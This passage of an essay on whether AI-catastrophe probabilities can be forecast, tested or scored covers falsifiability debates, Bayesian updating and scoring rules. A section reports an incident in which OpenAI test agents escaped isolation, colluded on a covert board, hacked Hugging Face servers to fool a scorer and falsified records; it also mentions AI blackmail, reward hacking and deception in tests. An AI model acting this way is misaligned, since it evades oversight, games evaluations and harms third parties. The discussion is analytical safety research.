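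They measured error by the squared distance from the truth, as in Joyce's argument, and averaged it. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average error of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average error of others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% | 24% |
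| Others' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 45% | 27% |

Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly did better than the others. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Specialists on borders had no advantage in forecasting borders, but both groups did better than someone would have done by giving every case the same probability, even the true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

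Forecasts also became less accurate over longer periods, and the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend and found that soon after fifty years, the border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%.

This is limited evidence against the view that political forecasts are worthless beyond a few years. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of success. There were few participants, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

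The study also provides little evidence for or against Deutsch's rule. Scientists had known how to build a nuclear bomb since 1945, so the forecasters only had to judge which countries would want one and be able to make it. An AI catastrophe would depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have been easier to forecast than border changes because the science behind them is better understood than the causes of border changes. If so, AI should be harder to forecast than either.

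The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war, which is closer to p(doom) because two nuclear powers had never fought one. On average, the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if a war had broken out, and the researchers point out that we will never know how close it came. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same estimate, 40% and 42%.

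### If nobody can predict doom, can anybody predict safety?

If the unpredictability of new knowledge makes it impossible to say that AI will probably destroy humanity, it also makes it impossible to say that AI almost certainly won't, because both claims depend on the same undiscovered ideas. By Deutsch's rule, LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is as much a prophecy as Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

In a 2011 talk, Deutsch said that attempts to predict the unknowable are "going to be biased towards bad outcomes". The LessWrong post *david deutsch on how to think about the future* asks how anybody could know this if the future is unknowable. The bias might arise because people can see today's dangers but can't imagine tomorrow's remedies, though they can't imagine tomorrow's dangers either. In 1900, for example, nobody foresaw nuclear power stations or nuclear bombs, which both came from the same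 physics. A commenter on the post added that anyone who knows their estimates are too gloomy should lower them until they no longer know which way they are wrong.

Deutsch's better answer is that his optimism isn't a forecast. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his book, he calls it "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". He means that no law of nature stops people from making progress, and that when they fail it is because they "did not know enough, in time". People might not learn how to control AI in time, so his optimism is compatible with extinction and gives no grounds for forecasting either doom or safety.

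Deutsch goes further in his reply to Bostrom, who compares inventing things to drawing beads from an urn. White beads are harmless inventions, a black bead is one that destroys civilisation, and Bostrom argues that if people keep drawing they will eventually get a black one. Deutsch told Walker that people should draw faster, because every white bead reduces the number of black ones by adding knowledge that helps people protect themselves.

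Suppose the first draw has a 1% chance of being black. If that chance never changes, people are certain to draw a black bead eventually. If each white bead reduces the chance on the next draw by a twentieth, the probability of ever drawing a black one is about 18%, but if each reduces it by a hundredth, the probability is about 63%. Deutsch may be right that knowledge protects people, but whether it protects them enough depends on how quickly the danger falls. That depends on inventions nobody has made, so by his own rule Deutsch can't know how quickly it will fall.

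Deutsch supports his reply by arguing that many past civilisations died because they knew too little about disease or farming, and none died from too much scientific knowledge. Popperians reject this kind of inference from past cases to future ones, but Deutsch presents it as an answer that Bayesians should accept by their own standards. Bayesians could reply that no earlier civilisation was able to build powerful AI.

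Masrani's comparison of AI doom with the Rapture has a similar problem. A Popperian could defend him by saying that he has only rejected a bad explanation, without predicting anything. Deutsch says that people should act on the theory whose rivals have failed under criticism, rather than on whatever might conceivably be true. Masrani also told Shapira that he hadn't read all of Yudkowsky's arguments and was open to changing his mind.

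Finding a mistake in an argument for doom doesn't explain why AI will be safe. We have good reasons to reject the Rapture, because it would break well-tested laws of physics, but no known law prevents a machine from becoming more capable than people and harming them. Masrani himself made a forecast when he said that humanity's bridge to the next century was solid. Chugg was more consistent when he declined to guess and asked to discuss the particular disagreements.

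A Popperian who rejects forecasts of both doom and safety can still want people to work on the danger. Deutsch says that nobody can estimate the chance of being hit by an object from the Oort cloud, yet he told Walker that people should be learning how to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships to stop one. Somebody who assigns no probability to doom could likewise support research on controlling AI. Deutsch didn't say how much of the world's money should go to the spaceships rather than to addressing other dangers, and his rule leaves him without probabilities for working it out.

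## Can the case for AI catastrophe be tested before the event?

Nobody can foresee the inventions that will decide whether AI destroys humanity. But people who expect a catastrophe may also make claims about AI that others can test today. How much others can test depends on the exact claims.

One claim is "AI will kill everyone by 2100". A single person alive in 2101 would refute it, but too late to guide anyone.

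A second claim is "if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies". To refute it, somebody would have to build such a machine with those methods, and people would have to survive. If governments ban superintelligence and the ban holds, nobody will find out whether the claim was true.

A third claim is "the risk is 10%", which, like Hubinger's figure, neither extinction nor survival could refute.

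People who make the case for AI catastrophe usually support it with claims about existing AI systems. They may say, for example, that training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its developers wanted. Researchers can test that claim now. The dispute is over whether the case contains enough claims that can be tested now, and whether its opponents would deny them.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

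In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title summarizes the second claim. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no evidence could contradict the book's theory. The three critics have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they say at the start, their opponents think the critics' work will destroy the world.

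In their summary, the book's thesis is that future AI systems trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which shaped human tastes in ways that would have been hard to predict, such as our enjoyment of ice cream.

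Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network, so they think it is more like an upbringing. A child raised where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably grow up to agree. One reader objected that developers can change every connection but don't choose the changes one by one. Developers pick a simple scoring rule, largely by trial and error, and the training procedure makes the changes.

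The critics want the theory to imply something about weaker systems, since they think it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They note that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely or never catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI system's goals, because its developers kept training it until it sounded friendly. The critics reply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

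The book's online appendix does offer evidence from existing systems. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and excessive flattery of users, and says that a theory of "alien drives" predicts them. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are human failings and fit a theory of "human drives" better.

This answer weakens the critics' main charge. If the misbehaviour counts against the theory of alien drives, and the absence of murderous plots does too, then the theory is testable and the evidence so far is against it. The critics can call the theory both untestable and contradicted by the evidence only if it has two versions, a natural one that the evidence contradicts and a vaguer one that fits any evidence. They come close to saying this when they write that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers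 would make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, but have since insisted that their theories were always compatible with both.

The theory of human drives is also hard to refute. Language models learn from human writing, and people have always blackmailed, cheated and flattered one another, so almost any misbehaviour by a model would count as human. Another reader pointed out that whether the theory is true might not matter, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Finding that AI has human drives therefore wouldn't show that it is safe.

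### Three replies

Some defenders say the argument rests on logic and doesn't need evidence from present systems. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems. He reasoned that if a person can think of a way for an AI system to deceive its trainers, a more capable system could presumably think of it too, even if no current one can. He also complained that when researchers produce such deception in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

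This is a good reason to believe such deception is possible. But Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours, and logic alone can't establish how unlikely that is, because it depends on what training does to a network, which is an empirical matter.

Yudkowsky has given a different reply, that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed after an hour. Barnett accepted in 2024 that such cases exist, but said they rest on well-tested theories and that he had seen no comparable theory of where advanced AI must end up. Another participant in that discussion added that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can also say where the asteroid will be next month, even if she can't say what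 colour it is. Similarly, a theory that predicts catastrophe should imply something about the years before it, though not everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect few warning signs. They describe a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. People can test their safety methods only before the gap, and the methods must work the first time after it. A system that behaved well only because it expected a rebellion to fail would pass every test before the gap. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change is so abrupt. They point out that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them.

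Defenders also credit Yudkowsky's institute with predicting reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But a reader of Barnett and colleagues traced the phenomenon to before the institute existed. In the 1998 paper *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A prediction that everybody in the field already accepts may come true without supporting one side over another.

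### One theory or a pair of rivals?

Barnett first made his complaint in 2024, against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He understood that several people there put the probability of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while his own estimate was below 20%. He argued that anyone with a theory good enough to justify such confidence should be able to use it to make new predictions about the years before doom.

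Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who is also very worried about AI, replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If the theory that AI will kill everyone and the theory that it won't make the same predictions about the next ten years, then observations from those years can't refute either. So it is a mistake to say "doom is unfalsifiable, so I believe in safety". Someone who believes in safety should instead say that she finds it more plausible for other reasons and doesn't expect to learn anything that would change her mind.

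Another participant disagreed, using the Second Coming as an example. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the theory that he never will, but if he doesn't, the theory that he will return some day isn't refuted. One theory is falsifiable and its rival isn't, so the relation can't be symmetric.

Both are right about different things. In Popper's strict sense, one of two rival theories can be falsifiable while the other isn't. "AI will kill everyone some day" resembles the prediction of a Second Coming, since no passing date can refute it. But Kokotajlo was concerned with how evidence shifts belief between rivals, and there the symmetry holds. An observation that triples the odds of one theory against the other cuts the reverse odds to a third. He added that every day without a Second Coming should slightly lower belief in it, and that scientists usually abandon theories after many small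 disappointments instead of one contradiction.

People who reject the case for AI catastrophe don't always make bold claims either. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They call this thesis "a very weak claim" and accept that many readers find it almost tautological. Nearly any event would be consistent with a thesis this weak. To test it against the case for catastrophe, someone has to derive more specific claims from it, as Kapoor and Narayanan later did about how quickly AI will cause harm.

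Kokotajlo thought talk of falsifiability was also useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid committing to anything their audience doesn't already expect. Anyone deciding whom to trust about AI can look at who makes specific predictions and offers to bet on them. By that measure, he rated Yudkowsky's institute above the average intellectual but below some other people who worry about AI, including himself.

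### Evidence has to be able to disappoint

Bayesians can express much of what Popper wanted without requiring that an observation contradict a theory outright. They require that a person who would count a result in favour of a theory also count its absence against the theory.

Suppose someone has a 10% credence in doom and is waiting for an experiment's result. She thinks a certain kind of deception is 80% likely to appear in the experiment if doom is coming and 40% likely if it isn't. The overall chance of seeing it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 44%.

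| Result | Chance beforehand | Credence in doom afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deception appears | 44% | 0.08 / 0.44 = 18% |
| Deception doesn't appear | 56% | 0.02 / 0.56 = 3.6% |

Her probabilities after the two results, weighted by how likely each result is, again average to her prior, so one result can support her view only if the other would count against it. It is a mistake to say that deceptive AI proves the danger and that honest AI proves it too because the system must be hiding something, since the two results can't both support the same view.

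But the two results don't have to be equally informative. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares are right that almost any AI system will seem friendly in ordinary use, and assume the probability of this is 90% if doom is coming and 99% if it isn't. A friendly system then lowers a 10% credence in doom only to 9.2%, while an unfriendly one raises it to 53%. It is therefore consistent to treat friendliness as weak evidence and unfriendliness as strong evidence, but not to treat friendliness as no evidence at all. Ten independent observations of friendliness would lower the credence from 10% to about 4%. A million conversations with one chatbot aren't a million independent observations, though, because a single round of training may explain them all.

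One commenter in the 2024 exchange used this rule against Yudkowsky's institute, arguing that since its researchers had grown more confident of doom over the years, they must have observed something that was more likely if they were right. In that case, their view had been open to refutation all along, and they should be able to say what would have made them less confident. Another commenter answered that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything. People do change their minds this way, but Bayes' theorem in its usual form doesn't account for it, because it assumes that they have already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Still, someone who becomes more confident of doom through reasoning alone can offer others an argument to examine but no new evidence.

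### When shared evidence produces agreement

Bayesians have often answered the complaint that priors are subjective by saying that evidence will eventually outweigh the priors. Savage proved a version of this in 1954. If two people start with different credences in a list of hypotheses and then see the same long series of observations, under certain conditions both will almost certainly end up nearly sure of the true hypothesis.

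The conditions are that the true hypothesis is on the list and that neither person has given it a probability of zero. The two people must also agree on how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. The hypotheses must imply different probabilities for the observations, and the observations must be like separate tosses of a coin, with none affecting the next.

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem, which does not require a list of hypotheses or separate tosses. If the two people agree about which possible histories have a probability of zero, and they see the same growing record, each should be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will converge.

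Anna and Ben are tossing a bent coin that lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Anna thinks there is a 1% chance that it is biased towards heads, and Ben thinks there is a 50% chance. Each head multiplies the odds of a bias towards heads by 7/3 and each tail multiplies them by 3/7, so fourteen heads in twenty tosses produce a combined likelihood ratio of about 880. The next table shows how much different ratios would change Anna's and Ben's estimates.

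| Combined likelihood ratio | Anna, starting at 1% | Ben, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |

They still differ if the ratio is 1,000, but both would bet heavily on the same side. If the ratio is near 1, their probabilities barely change, however many observations it is based on.

The theorems don't establish how long agreement will take. They describe what happens as the record grows without limit, and by then an AI catastrophe will either have happened or not. Anna and Ben also agree completely about what a head means, whereas people who argue about AI often start by disagreeing about what an observation means.

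### Rival views that fit the same record

This difficulty is the basis of an objection, published in 2026, to every precise p(doom). Its author does not oppose Bayesian methods, and he grants the forecaster unlimited computing power and perfect logic. He calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific approaches would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a giant asteroid impact is canonical, but he argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not.

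One reason he gives is that the record so far fits both sides. A theory on which doom comes later and a theory on which it never comes both predict another year of AI progress without extinction, so such a year gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 and everybody keeps their prior. Priors, in turn, depend on which ideas a person treats as basic. He contrasts Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, with Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about an asteroid. If simpler explanations get higher priors, each man can give his own expectations a high prior, because his way of describing the world makes them look simple. The author borrows a term from the economist Charles Manski to call the probability only "partially identified", meaning that the data confine it to a wide range but don't determine a point within it.

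His other reason is that new events may drive the two sides apart. Suppose a company releases a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Ben, who is at 50%, sees a dangerous new ability and thinks the news is twice as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. Anna, who is at 1%, sees a tool for repairing software and thinks the news is half as likely if doom is coming. Ben rises to 67% and Anna falls to 0.5%, so the gap between their odds grows from a factor of 99 to a factor of 396. If later events push them apart about as often as together, their disagreement will fluctuate instead of shrinking.

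A critic answered by imagining a planet whose inhabitants have never suffered a meteor strike but can see a meteor the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The critic said they would be foolish to call their chance of extinction unknowable, since they can work it out from physics. The critic thinks AI is similar, because people already know an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and politics that is relevant to the question. People who argue about AI doom do argue about these subjects. The author replied that the inhabitants agree about how meteors work, whereas the two sides of the AI debate disagree about the mechanism itself, and more facts don't help resolve that disagreement if both sides expected them.

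His mathematics shows what follows if both sides expected the same facts equally, but not that they did. Fitting a view to a surprise afterwards is also different from having predicted it. Suppose a sceptic is 90% confident that AI companies will take basic precautions. He thinks a serious escape by AI systems is 1% likely if they do and 50% likely if they don't, which comes to 5.9% overall. If an escape happens, he concludes that the companies were careless, and his view then explains it. But someone who had put the chance at 30% gave the escape about five times the probability he did, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour her by about five to one on that subject.

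The argument is strongest for events that nobody forecast in numbers, because each side can decide afterwards what it had expected. Most events in the history of AI have been of this kind.

### Surviving so far

Both sides accept that AI hasn't killed everyone yet, but this is weak evidence for either side, because most people who expect a catastrophe expect it from systems much more capable than past ones. Their theory and its rivals all implied that humanity would survive until now.

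Survival so far is evidence against the view that the danger has already begun. Suppose a person has a 10% credence that AI has carried a 10% yearly risk of extinction since 2023, and a 90% credence that it has carried none. Three years of survival have a probability of 73% on the first theory and 100% on the second, so her credence in the first should fall only to 7.5%, even though that theory is so alarming.

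In ordinary cases people could have observed either result, but nobody could ever observe that humanity had died out. Our survival still seems to be some evidence about the risk, though some people conclude that it is none. A man who has survived one round of Russian roulette, without knowing whether the six chambers held one bullet or five, has good reason to think there was one, even though he couldn't have reached the opposite conclusion. If he thought the two equally likely beforehand, he should now be 83% confident that there was one. Whichever view is right, a few safe years with weak systems can't establish that powerful ones will be safe. Near misses are more useful evidence, because people survive both the near misses and the quiet years and can compare them.

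### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The test was supposed to be isolated from the outside world. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI safety, got access to limited records for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a covert message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

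Both sides had predicted something like this, though not in any detail. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that there would be no simple relationship between what developers command and what an AI system comes to want, and had listed cheating on coding tasks as an early sign. Eight months before the attack, Barnett and his co-authors had written that the most plausible risks from AI were those with precedents in existing systems, and reward hacking was one of their two examples. The agents in the attack were trying to cheat on a test, so the type of misbehaviour gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two theories.

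Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got wrong about the attack before she helped investigate it for METR and Redwood. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, but hundreds had worked together. She had thought reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be a misunderstanding. She had assumed the agents wanted to steal answers, but most were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and that they tried hard to falsify records of their actions.

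Cotra has worried for years about AI taking over. She now thinks the attack was more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full takeover. This is a judgement of how serious the behaviour was, not of how probable a takeover is. Her surprise is not in itself evidence for doom, because it means the attack was improbable on her view too. The attack supports her view over a sceptic's only if the sceptic would have thought it even less probable. If she would have given it 5% and the sceptic 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 5, but neither had published a figure.

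The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Platformer, wrote that if he and others had posted the same events as a story on LessWrong, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose". So the attack closely resembled what pessimists feared. But people fear many things they don't predict, and recognising a fear in an event afterwards is easier than assigning it a probability beforehand.

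Several sceptics thought the attack was less serious than it appeared. Responding to OpenAI's first account of it, the computer scientist John Thickstun told the Hindustan Times, in *‘Primarily a PR story’*, that the company was advertising the power of its technology by calling it dangerous. He also pointed out that defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, noted in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI had disabled some of the usual safeguards for the test, and that the system had formed no high-level goal of its own. He still called the attack a wake-up call and wanted development to slow down or pause. The August investigation makes Thickstun's reading harder to defend, because outside researchers found more to worry about than OpenAI had first described.

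Other readers blame people. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to a popular account that described the agents as a civilisation with a conspiracy and brave comrades. She prefers OpenAI's own explanation, which was reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication. She also stresses that the company saw warning signs months earlier and did not act on them. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than managers' decisions risk making the company's defence for it.

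These are good points about responsibility, but they don't lower the risk. A company can be wholly to blame for an attack by agents that did what nobody wanted. A p(doom) usually includes a guess about how people will behave, so learning that a leading company neglected basic precautions is a reason to raise it. Similarly, Cotra's remark that the agents put pressure on one another "in a very human way" fits the theory of human drives, but it is no reason to think the risk is lower.

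Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how far apart the two expert communities were. People in AI safety mostly saw a failure of alignment, meaning the attempt to give AI systems the goals people intend, and they expect such failures to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Security specialists mostly saw a company that had skipped well-known precautions. This looks like the pattern the 2026 argument predicts, in which the two groups draw opposite lessons from the same event.

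But the attack also changed Kapoor and Narayanan's minds on three subjects. They admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their systems, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. On these subjects, the evidence did distinguish between rival views, and it counted against theirs.

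They think their "continuity hypothesis" has also held up. The hypothesis is, roughly, that AI will become dangerous gradually, with visible trouble before serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, the damage was relatively small, and the public reaction was fierce. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the same facts were "clear evidence" that nobody currently knows how to build such systems safely. The two readings are compatible. People noticed this failure while it was survivable, as the continuity hypothesis predicts, but that doesn't show that they will fix the problem before the next failure.

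The case for safety also rests on claims that can turn out false before any catastrophe, and some already have. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls that people used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies later obtained it by ordinary means.

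### Predictions that would separate the rivals

A prediction is useful if the two sides disagree about it now and researchers can check it while AI is still too weak to do irreparable harm. The two sides' arguments imply different answers to at least three questions.

| What researchers could measure | What pessimists should expect | What sceptics should expect |
|---|---|---|
| How often each new generation of agents breaks rules it has understood, under the same safeguards | No lasting fall, and perhaps a rise | A fall, as developers find and fix problems |
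| Whether training against one kind of cheating also reduces others in unfamiliar settings | Little reduction, or cheating that is harder to detect | A broad reduction |
| How the worst incidents change from year to year | Few warnings before a very large one | Slowly growing harm, with time to respond |

The first question bears directly on Barnett and colleagues' claim that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and correcting them. The measurement has to keep the safeguards fixed, because otherwise improved safeguards could be mistaken for better behavior by the agents. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more from investment in control than in alignment, so for them a separate test would be how often agents get past the best available safeguards.

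On the second question, pessimists can easily avoid refutation. If cheating disappears, they can say that the agents have learned to hide it. They may be right, but they have to say so in advance and accept some other result as evidence against their view. Researchers could, for example, secretly give a model a habit of cheating and see whether their methods detect it. If the methods find such habits nearly every time, finding none in an ordinary model should lower everybody's credence in hidden cheating.

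The third question is the hardest to use, because a year of small incidents fits both views and the observation that would most clearly support the pessimists is a disaster. Here the gap between "before" and "after" does protect their theory from tests, because no result from weak systems can show directly how a system will behave once it could win.

Under the proposal in the 2026 argument, opponents would agree on a precursor, an event that both think would come before catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing power by itself. They must also agree beforehand whether the event, or its absence by some date, should raise or lower their estimates. Otherwise, they could see the event happen and revise their estimates in opposite directions. Researchers have brought opponents together for weeks of debate to look for questions that could test their disagreement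 in this way.

If Anna and Ben could find five such tests, independent of one another, and agreed that each result would be four times as likely on one view as on the other, five results pointing the same way would have a combined likelihood ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024. If all five favoured doom, both of their probabilities of doom would rise above 90%. If all five went against it, Ben's would fall to about 0.1% and Anna's to about 0.001%.

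## Can a forecaster of rare and distant events be scored?

Tests like Anna and Ben's could take years, and governments have to make decisions about AI in the meantime. They might prefer to listen to whoever has forecast best in the past. That requires scoring the forecasters, and the usual scores work only for questions that already have answers.

### Two scoring rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one common score in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed another, the logarithmic or log score, two years later. Both are penalties, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of p, her penalties are:

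| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Log score | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

The Brier score is the squared distance that Tetlock used for his political forecasts. These are the penalties for a forecast of 1% and a forecast of 20%:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
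| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The Brier and log scores differ most for very small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecaster who said one in a million gets a Brier penalty of almost exactly 1, only slightly worse than the 0.98 for saying 1%. Her log penalty is 13.8, three times that for saying 1%. A forecaster who said zero gets an infinite log penalty, which later successes can't offset.

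Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true credence. If her credence is 20%, stating it gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Stating 1% would give about 0.20, and stating 30% would give 0.17.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters whose opinion is a wide range will report something near the top of it, because the penalty for saying too little can be so large. For example, a forecaster may think the risk from AI is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best answer is the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one. A Bayesian would reply that 0.5% is her credence, so she hasn't exaggerated. But anyone who hears only "0.5%" won't learn that she thinks the risk may well be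 negligible.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. A single forecast can't show this, because a single event happens either 0% or 100% of the time.

Testing forecasts of small probabilities takes an especially long record. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of a hundred independent events, and none of them happens. The chance of this is 37% if she is right and 90% if the true probability of each event is 0.1%, so the result is only weak evidence against her. With a thousand events, about ten should happen if she is right and about one if the lower figure is right, which makes the two possibilities much easier to tell apart.

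Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. Her average Brier penalty is 0.21, and she could reduce it only by learning to tell wet days from dry ones.

### Forecasters F and G

A p(doom) is a forecast of a single event, so any useful track record has to come from other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record would reveal little about how well someone estimates tail risks (improbable but very harmful events).

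Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event she is asked about. G knows it too, but he never forecasts below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better log score than G, and around a trillion for a better Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's habit from his record.

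G's lowest forecast is e, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events less likely than e, which make up a fraction e of the total. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is roughly e² under the log score and e³ under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. F's advantage can be distinguished from luck over N forecasts only if it is much larger than √(0.1/N), the standard deviation of the average score. This requires N on the order of 1/e⁴ for the log score and 1/e⁶ for the Brier score.

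But they assume that F and G forecast "two different sets of events", which makes the numbers enormous. F could easily score worse than G because her events included more surprises. If F and G answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99% of them, whatever happens, and only the remaining 1% affect the comparison.

The following calculation is not from Narayanan and Kapoor or any other published source, so it is set out here for checking. Let d be G's penalty minus F's on one question. If the true probability x is at least e, d is zero. If x is below e, the log score gives a d of about e − x when the event doesn't happen and −ln(e/x) when it does. Averaged over all questions, d has a mean of about e²/4 and a variance of about e²/4. Under the Brier score the mean is about e³/3 and the variance about e⁴/3. F has roughly a 95% chance of being ahead once her expected lead is 1.645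 standard deviations, which requires

N = 1.645² × variance / mean² ≈ 2.7 × variance / mean².

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 2.7 × 4/e² ≈ 108,000 | 2.7 × 3/e² ≈ 81,000 |
| Same questions, all probabilities below 1% | 2.7 × 4/e ≈ 1,080 | 2.7 × 3/e ≈ 810 |

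These formulas assume that F's total lead follows a bell curve. A more exact calculation, which accounts for how few of the rare events happen, raises the figures in the last two rows by about a quarter. F may also be slightly ahead much sooner, but only because none of the rare events has happened yet. At that stage, someone who called them all impossible would be ahead of F.

Forecasting sites already compare people on shared questions. GJ Open, for example, groups its questions into challenges and ranks participants in each by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

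### What is left of the objection

Nobody answers 100,000 questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an ordinary record won't expose G. A thousand questions about rare events would be hard work but not impossible, and if G's exaggeration is as extreme as they fear, even fewer would be enough to expose him. Suppose he gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%.

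A forecast of one in a million is much harder to verify. Even if the true probability were ten times higher, there would be a 5% chance that none of 300,000 such events happened. To distinguish F from a forecaster who never goes below one in a million, we would need about ten million questions about events less likely than that. Nobody could write that many questions, let alone ensure that the answers were independent.

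A long record of forecasts could show that someone habitually says 1% about negligible risks, but it couldn't confirm that the risk from AI is one in a million. Since no reference class clearly fits AI, a forecaster could judge the risks of plane crashes and dam failures very well and still misjudge the risk from AI.

### Predicting other forecasters

Answers to questions about the year 2100 will also come too late to reward forecasters for their effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting one another. The organisers recruit people with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they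 expect others to choose it. If forecasters expect the other team to aim for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

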